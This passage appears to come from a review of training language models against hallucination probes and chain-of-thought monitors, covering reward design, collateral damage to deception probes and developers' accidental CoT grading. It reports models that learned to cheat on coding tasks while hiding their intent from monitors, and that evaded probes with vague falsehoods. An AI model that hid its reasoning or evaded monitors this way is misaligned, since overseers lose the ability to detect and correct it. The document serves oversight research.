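| "I don't know" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Correct year, on another question | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −1.4 |

Without the rater, "I don't know" would score higher than both inventions. With the rater and a penalty weight of 2, the vague invention scores highest, so training rewards evading the probe even though an honest answer is available. At a weight of 8, "I don't know" scores slightly higher than the vague invention, but it also scores higher than giving the correct year when the model has it. Having raters check facts would remove the conflict more cleanly than a larger penalty.

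The model also has to be able to recognise an honest answer as the right choice, and it often can't when it processes a false association like a fact.

The developer can avoid much of the dispute by using the probe only to decide which claims to check, and letting an outside fact-check determine the reward. Checking only flagged claims would still reward evasion, because errors that don't trigger the probe would go unpenalized. Suppose the probe flags 20 of 100 claims, and the developer checks all 20 plus a random 10% of the other 80. If the penalty for an error found by the check is 1 point in a flagged claim and 10 points in an unflagged one, the expected penalty is 1 point for both. Evading the probe then doesn't increase the expected reward, and the developer checks about 28 claims instead of 100. However, the reward is noisier, since a few unflagged errors carry large penalties.

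*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses misbehaviour in general and suggests that when a detector finds a problem, developers can write down the principle the model violated and train on it. According to the post, this is less likely to produce hidden misbehaviour than simply penalising each case.

### Damage to other probes

Training against a hallucination probe could also damage probes for deception or sycophancy, which developers may need much more. Suppose both probes have weight vectors of length 1, at an angle θ to each other. If training moves the activations by a distance δ against the hallucination probe's direction, the deception probe's raw sum changes by

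Δz = −δ cos θ

With δ = 2 and a cosine of 0.3, a deceptive statement's sum falls from 1 to 0.4, and its score falls from 0.73 to 0.60. With a cosine of 0, neither would change. A new threshold would repair the deception probe only if honest statements moved by the same amount. This calculation is approximate even for the loss route, which it fits best.

The available comparisons suggest limited overlap between probes for different kinds of falsehood. Naboulsi's general truth probe detected invented citations no better than chance, and the factual probes of Ying and colleagues did little better on sycophantic answers. If the directions these probes use are nearly independent, training against one should do little direct harm to the others. But poor transfer also means that a deception probe can't be the probe kept out of training to check for hallucination. A good check has to detect the same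 errors as the training probe without failing for the same reasons, and probes different enough to be independent may detect different errors.

One reader of Nanda's post guesses that sending gradients through a single probe would mostly defeat that probe, while reinforcement learning would produce evasion that generalises to other probes. This is plausible when the model evades the probe by changing its wording. A vague falsehood that gets past a hallucination probe because it contains no entities may also get past other probes that respond to specific claims.

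Measurements are scarce, but the review cites a study in which reinforcement learning on coding tasks that rewarded cheating reduced the AUC of general deception probes from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. The drop occurred without any probe in the reward, and adding a probe penalty did not make it larger. Keeping probes out of the reward therefore does not guarantee that they will keep working.

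No one appears to have trained a model against a hallucination probe and then tested its deception or sycophancy probes. The closest measurement involving hallucination probes comes from Goodfire's experiment. Training rewarded the scores of two probes, and the recall of a third, the classification probe, barely changed on the policy's own answers. That is encouraging, but the policy changed little overall.

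Nanda suspects that the purpose of the training matters too. He expects that using a model's internals to teach it better coding style would do little harm to auditing, but thinks that training against reward hacking might make deception in general harder to detect. Training against hallucination could resemble either case. Teaching a model to leave out an unfamiliar date has little to do with deception, but changing how it represents a claim it has reason to doubt might have more to do with it.

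### Penalties on written reasoning

Developers face a similar choice with the reasoning that models write before they answer. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. The model learned to cheat without making it obvious in the reasoning. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Josh Levy pointed out that the monitor could read the reasoning but not the model's actions, so the model could avoid the penalty just by hiding its intention. A monitor that also read the code might have made an honest solution the easier option.

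Later work by Kaufmann and colleagues, summarised in the same post, divides the reward into one part for the output and one for the reasoning. When the two parts conflicted, training made the reasoning harder to monitor. They predicted that rewards that do not conflict would leave monitoring unaffected or improve it. The rater and the probe in the table above conflict in much the same way, but nobody has shown that the result also holds for activations.

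The review considers training on probes safer than training on reasoning monitors. Developers can keep probes for other layers in reserve or fit new ones afterwards, whereas no reasoning monitor can detect a computation that has moved out of the text. People also read the reasoning directly, which they could never do with activations. The review adds that the evasive text seen in probe experiments so far is fairly easy to spot by reading the model's reasoning. This is less reassuring for hallucination, because a model can make up a date without any written reasoning, and a fluent, vague falsehood may look ordinary until someone checks it.

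### What developers say about their own training

Developers' published commitments mostly concern written reasoning. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed, asked developers to consider how their decisions affect the ability to monitor reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents several large developers, made a firmer recommendation in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026), which advised them, all else equal, not to train reasoning to "look nice".

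OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes a model's reasoning as a private space where it can think without punishment. In May 2026, the company said in its *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* that it avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning. It also disclosed that some graders had accidentally received the reasoning of released models, but said it had found no clear evidence that this harmed monitoring.

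The safety organisation Redwood Research examined the evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI's researchers found no easily measured effect on the affected rewards, and their score for how well monitors could read the models stayed fairly constant. They repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and got the same result. Redwood considers this moderately strong evidence against serious damage.

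Anthropic had larger accidents. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the reward function received the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate, much smaller error had also affected Opus 4.6. Redwood praises Anthropic for reporting the errors and notes that its safety case for these models did not rely much on reading their reasoning.

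Redwood thinks inspecting the reward function's exact input for 100 random samples would probably have exposed the larger error. If 8% of samples are affected, the chance that 100 random samples include none of them is about 0.02%. The smaller Opus 4.6 error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same audit would have had at least a 99% chance of missing it.

No frontier developer appears to have published an equivalent rule for activation probes. Nanda would be very surprised to see probes used in frontier training soon, because they complicate software in which failures are expensive. One reader disagreed about the engineering and estimated that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days.

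A developer who adopted such a rule would have to enforce it. Redwood suggests changing only the reasoning in a sample and checking whether the reward changes. The same test would work for a stored probe score, but it would not detect a probe used to filter the training data or choose between checkpoints. The developer would need to audit those decisions separately.
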